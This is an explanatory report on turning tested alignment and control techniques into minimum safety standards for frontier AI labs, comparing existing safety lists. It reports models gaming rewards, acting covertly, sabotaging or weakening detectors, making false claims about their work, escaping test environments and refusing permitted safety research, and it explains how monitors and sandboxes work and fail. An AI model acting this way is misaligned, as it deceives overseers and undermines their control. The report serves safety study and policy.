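# Turning tested alignment and control techniques into minimum safety standards for frontier AI labs

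## What would a minimum safety standard for frontier labs consist of?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the best-known examples. Over the past few years, these companies and academic and government researchers have tested many techniques for making models behave as intended and for limiting the damage when a model misbehaves. There is reasonable evidence that some of these techniques work, but each lab still largely decides for itself whether to use them, on which models and how thoroughly.

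A minimum safety standard would take part of that decision away. It sets out in writing a baseline of practices that every frontier lab should have in place, in enough detail for someone else to check whether a lab meets it. One entry might require labs to keep a model off the open internet while they test its hacking skills. Another might require a second model to monitor the first whenever it works on the lab's own computers. To be checkable, each entry has to specify what the lab must run, at which stage of a model's life, over how much of the model's activity, and what test shows that it works.

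### How a frontier model is made, and where safeguards fit

Development starts with pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but does not yet reliably do what a user asks. Safeguards at this stage apply to the data, such as removing texts that contain dangerous knowledge before training begins.

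Developers then train the base model further to make it useful and shape its behavior. A central method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a reward for a good result or a penalty for a bad one. The reward may reflect human preferences or come from a program that checks the answer automatically, as with mathematics or code. Because the reward only approximates what developers want, a model can learn reward hacking, which means scoring well in training or a test without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might alter the tests that grade its program and leave the program broken.

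Many models now train as agents that use tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision, so they can do harm before training ends. Labs therefore confine them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that restricts what a model can reach. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its long-term aim is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting.

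Developers run evaluations between rounds of training and again before release. Some measure dangerous capabilities, such as skill at finding software flaws, and others test whether the model misbehaves when it has the opportunity. The results do not reliably predict what happens in real use, partly because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is, or may be, being tested. Evaluations also need their own safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, paused its riskiest hacking tests after agents in one of them acted against real people. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes what it changed before resuming: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a review of how it designs them.

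The next stage is internal deployment, when a lab uses a model for its own work, often before any release. Outsiders know little about this stage, and unexpected problems can appear during it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model that the company had trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access. Suitable safeguards for this stage are limits on what the model can access, monitoring while it works, and a way to stop it quickly.

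Labs usually release a model to customers through an app or programming interface they control, which lets them filter harmful requests and answers, watch for misuse, and update the model. A lab that publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, loses much of this control because it cannot recall the copies and other people can remove the safeguards more easily.

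In practice the stages overlap, since developers go back and forth between training and testing, but a standard that began at release would still miss a good deal of risk. In October 2026, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* warned that progress had outpaced several risk management practices, especially because risks now emerge earlier, during model development.

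### Alignment techniques, control techniques and monitors

An alignment technique makes a model more likely to behave as its developers intend. For example, developers can reward a model in training for admitting that it could not finish a task instead of bluffing. A control technique limits the harm a model can do even if it does not behave as intended. For example, a model in a sandbox cannot send a stolen file to anyone as long as the sandbox is secure, regardless of what it learned in training.

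Alignment and control techniques need different kinds of evidence. The evidence for an alignment technique is that a model behaves well in tests, but that behaviour may not carry over to real work. A control technique has to work even if the model is misbehaving, so a tester can instruct a model to misbehave and see what the technique misses, although a model following such instructions may be less inventive than one that misbehaves unprompted. Control matters because, as UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states, alignment is not solved.

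One control technique relies on the chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they act or answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this reasoning with a riddle about a dark thing that starts high up, gets ground, and ends up under water. A model without written reasoning answered "sugar cube" and justified it at length. A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as candidates, wrote that height has little to do with pencils or candles, and answered "coffee bean". Anyone reading the second model's text can follow how it reached its answer, or at least how it appears to have reached it.

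Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning, actions and other evidence. A monitor is a system that reads such evidence and raises an alarm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes it as now common to use one language model to review another's actions, its chain of thought, or both. Suppose a lab asks an agent to repair a faulty program, and the agent writes in its reasoning that it will delete the failing test. The monitor can flag the plan and block the deletion. Monitoring is live when the check happens while the model works, soon enough to intervene.

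The two measures of a monitor's performance are recall, the share of real violations it flags, and the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless activity it flags. Neither means much alone, since a monitor that flagged everything would have perfect recall.

### From research finding to law

Good evidence for a technique does not oblige anyone to use it. A research finding describes what happened under stated conditions, for instance that a monitor caught nine in ten planted violations in an experiment. The technique becomes a best practice when knowledgeable people start recommending it. UK AISI is working with companies on such practices and hopes they could later inform formal standards, but it has said it does not seek to mandate requirements.

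A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise, and a company that breaks one mainly risks its reputation. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish protocols for evaluating and mitigating severe risks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such protocols, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

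A technical standard sets out requirements and how to check them. A fire door standard, for example, specifies how long a door must hold back flames and how a laboratory tests it. Companies may adopt a standard voluntarily, a customer may insist on it, or a legislature may write it into law.

Only a law binds a company whether or not it agrees, and a law need not name any technique. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the expertise, and gives government bodies power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have taken up similar approaches.

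These laws leave a good deal to the companies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets them, and noted that its separate Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond what they require. Those practices may be valuable, but the company can drop or weaken them without breaking the law.

### A threshold rule and a technique rule

SB 53 requires frontier safety frameworks, in which companies state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Most frameworks set thresholds, but the prescribed response can be as open-ended as Amazon's "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards," quoted in METR's comparison. The frameworks seldom commit a company to a particular technique at a particular level of performance.

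Two invented rules show the difference. The first sets only a threshold:

> If tests show that a model could substantially help someone carry out a major cyberattack, the company will apply appropriate safeguards before releasing it.

The second names a technique, its coverage and its test:

> Whenever a model can run code on the company's systems, including during training and internal deployment, a separate monitor must read its reasoning and actions and be able to halt it. Every three months an outside tester plants 200 violations among ordinary sessions. The monitor must flag at least 180 of them, and no more than 1% of harmless sessions.

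Under the first rule, an inspector can check whether the company ran the tests and whether it then took some action. The company decides what counts as "appropriate", and the rule requires nothing until a model crosses the threshold and approaches release. The second rule sets requirements the inspector can measure. The monitor needs a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, and any session without a monitor is a breach, regardless of what the model did.

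A technique rule can also create a lot of work for reviewers. Suppose the lab runs 100,000 such sessions a day, of which ten contain a real violation. A monitor that just passes would catch about nine of the ten and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so reviewers would check roughly 110 flagged sessions for each real violation they found. The test also gives only a rough estimate of recall. A monitor that catches 180 of 200 planted violations could have a true recall from about 85% to 93%, and planted violations may be easier to spot than real ones.

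One advantage of the threshold rule is that a company can switch to a better safeguard as soon as one appears, while the technique rule requires every lab to keep using monitors until someone rewrites the rule.

### Why the demand has grown

Calls for minimum safety standards are older than most of the alignment and control techniques. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) called for a process to set safety standards for frontier developers and proposed four initial ones: risk assessment, outside scrutiny, deployment rules based on the assessed risk, and monitoring after release. They expected stricter standards to follow, including the use of state-of-the-art alignment techniques, but judged that such practices were still at an early stage. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) encouraged companies to publish their safety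 policies before a summit that November, when there was little else to ask for.

By 2026 there were more techniques to choose from and more reasons to want them, chiefly a series of incidents that summer in which AI agents escaped test environments. In November, a committee of British MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concluded that such incidents had damaged public trust. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists gaps in areas including controls on training and internal deployment, enforceable containment, and safety evidence before release.

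*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), citing CNN, reported that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. Such testing would be narrower than a standard for how labs train and use the models.

The most direct support for a minimum standard comes from the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of frontier labs and government institutes. The contributors judged that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods would not be enough unless developers had stronger incentives to adopt them. They listed prompting, fine-tuning (further training on selected data), red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and monitoring as the neglected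 methods.

That judgement needs some care because the summary refers to "many" incidents, while the chapter on building safer systems says only that some could likely have been prevented, and neither gives a count. The contributors were also considering a wide range of harms. They thought the science was comparatively mature for sexual abuse imagery, where the obstacle is adoption, but much less mature for systems of many interacting agents. They met in May, before the summer's incidents, so their judgement does not cover those.

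*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes between problems on which scientists have not agreed, problems where AI fits badly with established risk management, and problems where companies fall short despite apparent agreement on what to do. A minimum standard can do most about the last group. Where scientists have not agreed, a requirement would make every lab adopt an answer that may be wrong.

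The main difficulty is that a technique must be effective enough to require, cheap enough for every lab to run and likely to last, and few techniques clearly meet all three conditions. For example, UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with limits that researchers poorly understand. The trade publication eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) put the extra computing for OpenAI's safety monitoring at 20% during development, which a smaller lab would find harder to afford. Durability may be the hardest condition to meet. Taylor and colleagues found in their tests of frontier models that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated, so a rule written around today's monitors could still bind labs after those monitors had stopped catching much.

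## Which lists of safety techniques already exist, and where do they agree?

Since 2023, researchers, companies and governments have published lists of what a careful lab should do, and a minimum standard could draw on them. The lists overlap a good deal. Most include limits on what a model can reach, monitoring of what it does, and a way to stop it. Few specify how well these safeguards have to work, so an inspector would have little to measure.

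The lists also differ in purpose, which affects how much of each could go into a standard. A researcher writing for labs that already want to be careful can just state goals. An industry body describes what its members do, including practices that may not work. OpenAI and several US agencies have recently written lists that are closer to operating instructions, and these come nearest to rules that someone else could check.

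### Early requests and researchers' lists

In 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes* asked companies to publish their safety policies. An outsider could easily check whether a company had done so, but a poor policy would have satisfied the request.

Independent researchers asked for more. Zach Stein-Perlman's *What AI companies should do*, a 2024 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, lists actions that Stein-Perlman thought a responsible lab should take even if its competitors did not, because they were important and not too burdensome. They range from protecting model weights to planning for AI that could replace top human scientists. Some, such as encouraging staff to discuss risks in public, would be out of place in a technical standard.

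Stein-Perlman's list assumes that a lab acts alone and loses ground to its rivals with every burdensome precaution, so it leaves out measures that would make sense only if every lab took them. Stein-Perlman notes that coordinated action would justify more burdensome measures. A minimum standard is a form of coordinated action, so it could require more than the list does. But the list was written for labs that already take safety seriously, and a standard must also work for less responsible labs, which Stein-Perlman would press mainly for transparency.

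Many of the items are hard to check. Stein-Perlman admits that some amount to doing good things in an area without specifying what to do. The entry on control is more detailed than most. It covers scheming, which means behaving safely while subtly undermining safety measures to gain power. By the time a model could plausibly do this, the lab should be ready to monitor and audit its work, and to test those defences on the assumption that the model is scheming. If the lab catches a model scheming, it should tell everyone and either pause deployment or go on high alert. An inspector could ask to see the test results, but the entry sets no pass mark and lets the lab decide when scheming has become plausible.

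In the entry on security, Stein-Perlman thought that defences against the best state hackers would be too burdensome to run all the time, and proposed that labs prepare to install them quickly, for example within three months. As an example of reasonable upper limits, Stein-Perlman gave $10 billion to set up, $10 billion a year to run, and a 75% slowdown in research. Labs would need to start early because AI cannot do much to speed up physical work such as refitting data centres. An inspector could not easily confirm that a lab could do this in three months without making it try. It would be easier to check whether the lab had published a plan, or a summary from the specialists it hired to attack its systems, both of which Stein-Perlman suggested.

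Some of the items that are easiest to check appear in a footnote listing less important or more speculative ideas. They include upload limits, which restrict how much data can leave the systems that hold the model weights, and access controls that require approval from more than one person. An engineer could confirm either by inspecting the system.

Stein-Perlman chose the items by judgement and mostly did not justify them in the post. By Stein-Perlman's own account, almost none of the list is original, and much of it came from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Stein-Perlman was also unsure whether two of the entries, preventing misuse and letting outside auditors assess deployment decisions, were worthwhile. The concern about auditors was that they might achieve little if only one lab invited them in, which would not apply if a standard required every lab to do so.

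*What AI companies should do* also cites other lists, including *The Checklist* (2024) by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman. Stein-Perlman describes it as a collection of goals for a lab. Goals are useful for planning, but it is hard to check whether a lab has met them. If a standard required labs to "keep internal models under control", two competent inspectors could disagree about whether the same lab complied.

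### The industry's catalogue

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that develop frontier models, has published a report on "frontier mitigations", measures that protect against severe harm from advanced models. The report covers measures that the Forum's members use or are researching, so it reflects current practice and gives little guidance on the minimum a lab should do. It concentrates on three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI that acts or carries out AI research without supervision.

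The Forum sorts the measures into five categories:

- **Capability limitation** keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model. Developers can filter the training data, or try to erase the knowledge afterwards, which researchers call unlearning.
- **Behavioural alignment** trains a model to refuse harmful requests and to keep to appropriate goals when it works on its own.
- **Detection and intervention** uses filters and monitors to find signs of trouble and respond to them.
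- **Access control** governs who can use a model and what the model itself can reach. It includes identity checks for customers as well as sandboxes for agents.
- **Supporting ecosystem** measures help other people defend themselves, for example by sharing information about threats.

These categories only partly match the division between alignment and control techniques. Behavioural alignment covers alignment techniques, and sandboxes and monitors are control techniques. Data filtering happens during training but works more like control, because a model that never learned how to make a particular weapon is less able to help someone make one, even if it behaves badly. The Forum notes that this protection is incomplete because a user can supply the missing knowledge later.

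The weaknesses the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges may be the most valuable part of its report for someone drafting a standard. The Forum says unlearning may be reversible with fairly modest effort, and that developers currently rely more on measures applied after deployment. Requiring every lab to use unlearning would therefore lock in a method that the industry itself regards as exploratory. The Forum also acknowledges that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo a model's alignment training.

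The report is much less useful as a source of rules. It names several kinds of detector, including probes, which are simple tests run on a model's internal activity, and separate language models that review text. But it does not set how much of a model's activity a detector should cover or how many violations it should catch. The Forum says the right choice depends on the setting, the likely attacker, the company's resources and the risk it will accept. This fairly describes how companies decide, but it would allow almost any choice.

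The Forum comes closer to a checkable requirement when it describes how developers test their safeguards. They test each one separately, which makes weaknesses easier to locate, and then test them together, because safeguards that work alone can fail in combination. The testers might be an internal team, outside specialists, or researchers with special access. A standard could adopt this two-stage test almost unchanged, but it would need to specify who does the testing and what counts as passing.

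The Forum also left out organisational security, risk governance and safety culture. A baseline built from this report alone would include several ways to monitor a model but no rule about who may stop a training run.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI divided its guidelines of 28 September 2026 into technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents, which are cases where a model acts against its developers' intentions. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), by the Chinese financial journalist 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), gives much of the detail item by item.

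OpenAI wants safety documentation for each run, and the technical part covers alignment training, containment and live monitoring. For alignment training, the lab reviews its training data with software and people, and adjusts the graders that determine which answers get a reward. It uses AI agents to find and repair faulty training tasks, which encourage reward hacking. It also tracks evaluation awareness and any resulting change in behaviour.

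For containment, the lab secures both the sandbox and the research computers that host it with several layers of defence, and keeps attacking those defences to find weaknesses. It stores records of everything agents do during reinforcement learning, evaluation and internal deployment in a form nobody can alter, so investigators can rely on them if a problem comes to light months later.

The monitoring system must have high recall on known kinds of misbehaviour. Priority alerts carry a deadline, and if nobody acknowledges one in time, the affected training run pauses automatically. This rule is sensible because a missed alert can then delay the research but can't let the run continue.

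The operational part is more unusual. After the training team makes its safety argument, another team member looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent with a separate risk estimate. The training team has to respond. The argument then goes to senior leaders, who according to Bu include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

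Suppose three reviewers can each veto a run, each has a 50% chance of spotting a serious flaw, and their judgements are independent. At least one of them would then spot the flaw 87.5% of the time. But if each reviewer also wrongly objected to 5% of sound runs, about 14% of sound runs would face a veto. In reality, the reviewers read the same document and work for the same company, so they are likely to miss the same things. The written dissent may help, since it gives them an argument that the training team did not write.

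OpenAI also wants to use performance reviews to hold leaders accountable for the runs they are responsible for. Its internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, should be able to read the safety argument, and auditors should have enough access to verify it. The lab should also have a plan ready for pausing every affected run at once if someone finds a problem that undermines the argument, such as a new security flaw.

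According to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, a lab that finds a model is misaligned should also be able to identify everything it used that model for, such as producing training data or grading other models. Without a record of these uses, the lab could withdraw the model and still train the next one on its output.

After a serious incident, researchers should investigate the cause with experiments, such as repeating the training process or removing parts of it to see how the behaviour arose. The lab should give staff regular updates and let them apply to see the original records. It should tell affected third parties as soon as possible and, once the investigation ends, publish its findings and what it has changed.

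Many of these items are specific enough to inspect. To test the automatic pause, for example, an inspector could set off a harmless alert, tell staff to ignore it, and see whether the run stops. The inspector could also try to alter a stored record, and ask for the dissent, the training team's reply and each leader's decision.

However, Bu's account of the guidelines rarely gives a number where one would settle the matter. It does not specify how much recall counts as "high" or how long staff have to acknowledge an alert, so one lab might allow ten minutes and another a full day, and both could claim to follow the same rule. Some of the procedural items are easy to check but also easy to perform badly. For example, a check that the file contains a colleague's dissent would pass even if the dissent were weak.

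The items reflect what OpenAI had learned from its own training runs, and the company described them as initial guidelines that it expected to revise. IT之家 reported that OpenAI had announced a pause in training its latest models earlier the same day, after growing reports of AI agents gaining access to sensitive areas. The guidelines are therefore partly a response to recent failures, which gave OpenAI practical knowledge that an outside author would lack but may also have drawn its attention towards failures of that kind. In November, OpenAI followed them with *Managing frontier AI risk*, which arranges its safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

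### Government lists of October 2026

UK AISI published its post on best practice two weeks after OpenAI's guidelines. The Prime Minister had promised on 22 September to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely, and the institute has a leading role in that work. The post sets out the new practices and controls that UK AISI thinks frontier developers need most urgently, based on three years of testing and studying their models, though UK AISI does not seek to mandate them.

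A lab like OpenAI knows its own systems in great detail, but an outside tester can compare several companies' models and so can better tell a general weakness from one lab's mistake.

UK AISI has since gone into more detail on monitoring. In its December primer, it explains that an agent can do more harm if it has more access or works in a more critical setting, such as national infrastructure, financial services or AI safety research. A standard could use the same two factors to decide how closely labs must monitor an agent. An agent that can change the lab's own training code would need constant live monitoring, while one that only drafts text in a closed sandbox might need less.

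The most detailed government list is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency, and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies use "super intelligence" where most other authors use "AI". The practices follow the stages of an incident, from preparation through detection, response and recovery to reporting.

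The agencies took this sequence from established cybersecurity guidance, and many of the controls refer to an entry in NIST's cybersecurity framework. A company with a security department will already have people who understand these entries, and an auditor will know how to inspect many of them. The agencies acknowledge that AI agents raise new problems, because they are hard to predict and can act on their own.

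The first technical control is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. Where possible, agents should run on computers that the lab discards after a single use. They should communicate with each other only through intended channels. If an agent needs a network connection, the lab should route it through a monitored gateway and, where possible, permit only destinations on an approved list. The lab should also restrict any way for an agent to copy model weights or run a model without monitoring.

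NIST, NSA and CISA tell labs to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit security weaknesses. They advise labs to test their controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them, but to use AI testers only where an agent that exceeded its instructions could not harm critical systems. Labs should also be able to block or stop an agent quickly, with some of these responses automated. After an incident, labs should verify and strengthen their containment before letting agents resume work.

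The agencies also offer a useful definition of a control incident: an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. The incident need not harm anyone outside the company or involve hacking. For example, an agent could cause one by making an unauthorised payment. If an attacker planted the instruction, the agencies do not treat the agent's response as the primary cause of a control incident. They also define a near-miss, so a standard could require companies to record the occasions when luck prevented an incident.

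However, the agencies have not settled how to grade an incident's severity. They advise each organisation to establish its own scoring, and they name severity scores as an area for future work. Until there is a shared scale, two labs could score the same event differently, and a rule requiring them to report "serious" incidents would depend on each lab's judgement.

Several controls are close to being checkable rules. An inspector can compare an approved list of network destinations with the connections that agents made. Someone would have to replace words such as "where possible" and "rapidly" and decide which exceptions to allow. A drafter might write that an agent under test may reach only approved destinations, that a named person must sign each exception, and that the exception expires after a week.

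The ten practices barely cover how to train a model to behave well. The closest control is to tell agents clearly what their task is and where its limits lie. A lab could follow the whole document and still train a model that routinely tried to get around those limits, so the document can supply only part of a baseline.

### Where the lists agree

The table compares eleven practices across four of these lists. A dash means the practice is not among a list's main items. The last column shows whether the practice recurs across lists and, if so, whether the wording is firm enough to check.

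| Practice | *What AI companies should do* | Frontier Model Forum | OpenAI, via Bu | NIST, NSA and CISA | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting what a model can reach | Prevent escape | Sandboxes and permissions | Sandbox with layered security | Least privilege and approved network destinations | Recurs; checkable in the agencies' version |
| Monitoring what a model does | Monitor and audit in deployment | Several kinds of detector | High recall, deadlines for alerts | Monitor for unexpected activity | Recurs; no required level |
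| Testing the safeguards | Test as if the model were scheming | Test separately and together | Continuous attacks on own defences | Test before use; validate monitors | Recurs; no pass mark |
| Stopping a model or training run | Pause or high alert after scheming | Proportionate intervention | Automatic pause after an unanswered alert | Rapid block or shutdown | Recurs; checkable in OpenAI's version |
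| Training a model to behave well | "Maybe" train it to refuse | Several training methods | Review data, graders and tasks | – | Recurs in vague wording |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | Unlearning, in a footnote | Data filtering and unlearning | – | – | Recurs in vague wording |
| Protecting model weights | Ability to add extreme security quickly | – | – | Restrict routes for copying weights | Recurs; partly checkable |
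| Access for auditors | Auditors publish summaries | Outside testers, as an option | Enough access to verify the safety argument | Work with independent auditors | Recurs in vague wording |
| Telling others about incidents | "Tell everyone" about scheming | Reporting and early-warning systems | Notify those affected, publish findings | Notify those affected and government, inform public | Recurs; no shared severity scale |
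| Written dissent and individual vetoes | – | – | Both | – | Appears once; checkable |
| Incident drills | – | – | – | Drills and simulations | Appears once; checkable |

All four lists include some form of containment, monitoring, testing of safeguards, and a way to intervene. This agreement is weaker support than it would be if the lists were independent. Stein-Perlman took most of the ideas from other researchers. The Forum's catalogue describes what its members do, and OpenAI is a member, so the agreement between the catalogue and OpenAI's guidelines partly counts one company twice. The US agencies drew on earlier cybersecurity guidance, and UK AISI develops its advice with industry and with a centre inside NIST.

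The company policies that METR compared also share an origin, the Seoul commitments. Every policy METR originally studied includes capability thresholds, but because of that shared origin, this is weak evidence that separate teams each judged thresholds to be the best approach. METR's comparison also refers to another list, the EU's Code of Practice.

Some of the agreement still comes from independent reasoning. Researchers who worry about scheming start from the possibility that a model may be working against its developers, while security agencies draw on decades of experience with human intruders and faulty systems. Both groups conclude that a lab should restrict access, monitor its systems and be ready to shut them down. If one line of reasoning is wrong, the other still supports those practices.

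Even fully independent agreement among the lists would show only what knowledgeable people recommend, which is no substitute for testing safeguards with planted violations. The lists also don't show how much each safeguard adds to the others. If a good sandbox already prevents a certain kind of harm, a second measure against it may add little, but an author making a list still has good reason to include both.

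Agreement among the lists is better evidence that a practice is feasible. OpenAI wrote its guidelines for its own training runs and would bear the cost of following them, and Bu reported that the company was already putting them into effect. A large lab that called automatic pauses impractical would have to explain why a competitor had adopted them. The argument is weaker for a smaller lab, which may not have the staff to answer urgent alerts at night.

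Practices can also recur because their wording is vague. Nearly everyone can accept that auditors should have "enough" access, since nobody has yet had to say which files they may open. Drafters would probably disagree once they had to specify the details. If a practice appears in only one list, others may not have considered it, or it may have fallen outside their subject. The agencies, for example, were writing about incidents and had little reason to discuss who approves a training run. The written dissent takes little effort and leaves a document to inspect, so it deserves consideration even though it appears in only one of the four lists.

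The lists also have a gap for labs that publish their model weights. Many of their recommendations assume that the lab still runs the model and can monitor it, restrict its access or shut it down. Stein-Perlman recommends that labs keep the weights private once a model might have dangerous capabilities, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts that providers of open weights may need different practices. The same rules could apply to every lab during training and internal deployment, but a lab that intends to publish a model's weights would need to meet additional requirements before release.

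## How well do techniques applied in training and testing work?

Most of the lists include training models to behave well, but few describe how to do it. Researchers have tested several specific methods, some with good results. Making one of these methods a standard would require evidence that it will also work on other labs' future models.

The *International AI Safety Report* update published shortly before the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes the overall effectiveness of technical safeguards as uncertain. Developers release models so quickly that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data on them. Researchers also lack shared metrics, which makes it hard to compare results across labs.

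### Training against covert behaviour

A model behaves covertly when it secretly breaks a rule or deliberately does badly on a test. The main study of training against this is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception.

Deliberative alignment starts from a short written specification, which in this study prohibited deceiving anyone or acting covertly. A model works through example tasks with the specification in view and writes out how the specification applies. Developers keep the good examples, remove the specification from them and train the model on the result, so that it learns to apply the principles without seeing them. They then use reinforcement learning, in which a grader with access to the specification rewards answers that comply with it.

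The researchers tested two OpenAI models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The evaluations gave the models a reason to misbehave, so these rates do not measure how often the models would misbehave in ordinary work.

The models may also have improved less than the reduction suggests. Their chains of thought often mentioned that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour, and they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. Such training could instead teach a model to hide its misbehaviour better, which would also lower the measured rate.

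A newer model can behave worse than an older one. UK AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, and was much more likely to produce outputs that were misleading compared with its chain of thought. Opus 4.7 did not appear to do either. UK AISI was not testing deliberative alignment, but its results are a good reason to repeat any before-and-after measurement on each new model.

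### Keeping reward hacking from spreading

If a lab's training tasks reward cheating, the model may also misbehave in unrelated situations. Researchers have found that training a model in one bad habit can have this effect, which they call emergent misalignment. Bengio and colleagues describe models that learned to write insecure code and then gave malicious advice on unrelated topics.

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward hacking has the same effect. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat. It also cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage research, without being trained to do either. When the researchers asked it to help build a detector for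 reward hacking, it tried to weaken the detector 12% of the time.

Ordinary safety training only partly fixed this. After training on chat-style conversations, the model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. It would therefore have passed a standard that tested only how a model answers questions.

The most direct remedy is to repair the flawed tasks so that cheating never earns a reward. In Anthropic's study, preventing the reward hacking also prevented the wider misbehaviour. The difficulty is finding the flaws. Suppose a lab has 100,000 training tasks, 2% of them can be cheated, and the lab finds and repairs 90% of those. The model would still train on 200 tasks that reward cheating. A standard could require an outside tester to check a random sample of tasks and set a maximum acceptable number of flaws found.

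Inoculation prompting is a way to limit the harm from training flaws that remain unfixed. During training, the developer adds an instruction saying that exploiting the flaw is acceptable in this setting. The model may still cheat, but because it has permission, it is less likely to learn that breaking rules is acceptable in general. The developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model. In Anthropic's study, this reduced wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time in training.

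Those figures come from a deliberately bad training run, in which researchers gave the model knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks that allowed it. A normal run might produce less misbehaviour. The misbehaviour may also just have become harder to find. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers, so that a model behaves well until something in its situation sets off the old behaviour. Inoculation prompting seems especially prone to this because it ties cheating to a particular instruction, and a user might later write something similar.

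Newer models appear to cheat less. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated an average of about 10% of the time on a set of tasks that tempt models to cheat, compared with about 30% for the next-best model, Opus 5.5.

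However, Fable 5.2 made false claims about some of its solutions, which at first led peralice to think that the automatic grader had wrongly marked those solutions as cheating. It also cheated on a flawed task from a public benchmark. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Even a solid finding that cheating had declined would not show whether the cause was better tasks, inoculation prompting or the model recognising the test.

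### Alignment tests before release

Labs use alignment tests to find out how a model behaves after training, and automated audits let them run many more tests than people could by hand. In an audit, one model invents a scenario and plays the user and any tools. The model under test responds as if the work were real, and a third model scores the transcript for signs of deception, sabotage or other misbehaviour.

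UK AISI adapted Petri, Anthropic's open-source framework for such audits, to simulate a coding agent working inside an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether four models from two labs would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but two Claude models frequently refused to take part in the research. Such refusals are a problem for a lab that wants help with safety work, and they leave testers fewer sessions in which they could observe sabotage.

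A test that finds no misbehaviour can still miss rare cases. If a tester ran 300 independent sessions and found no sabotage, the true rate could be as high as about 1%. UK AISI also notes that it tests only a limited number of scenarios, and a model might misbehave in one that nobody thought to include.

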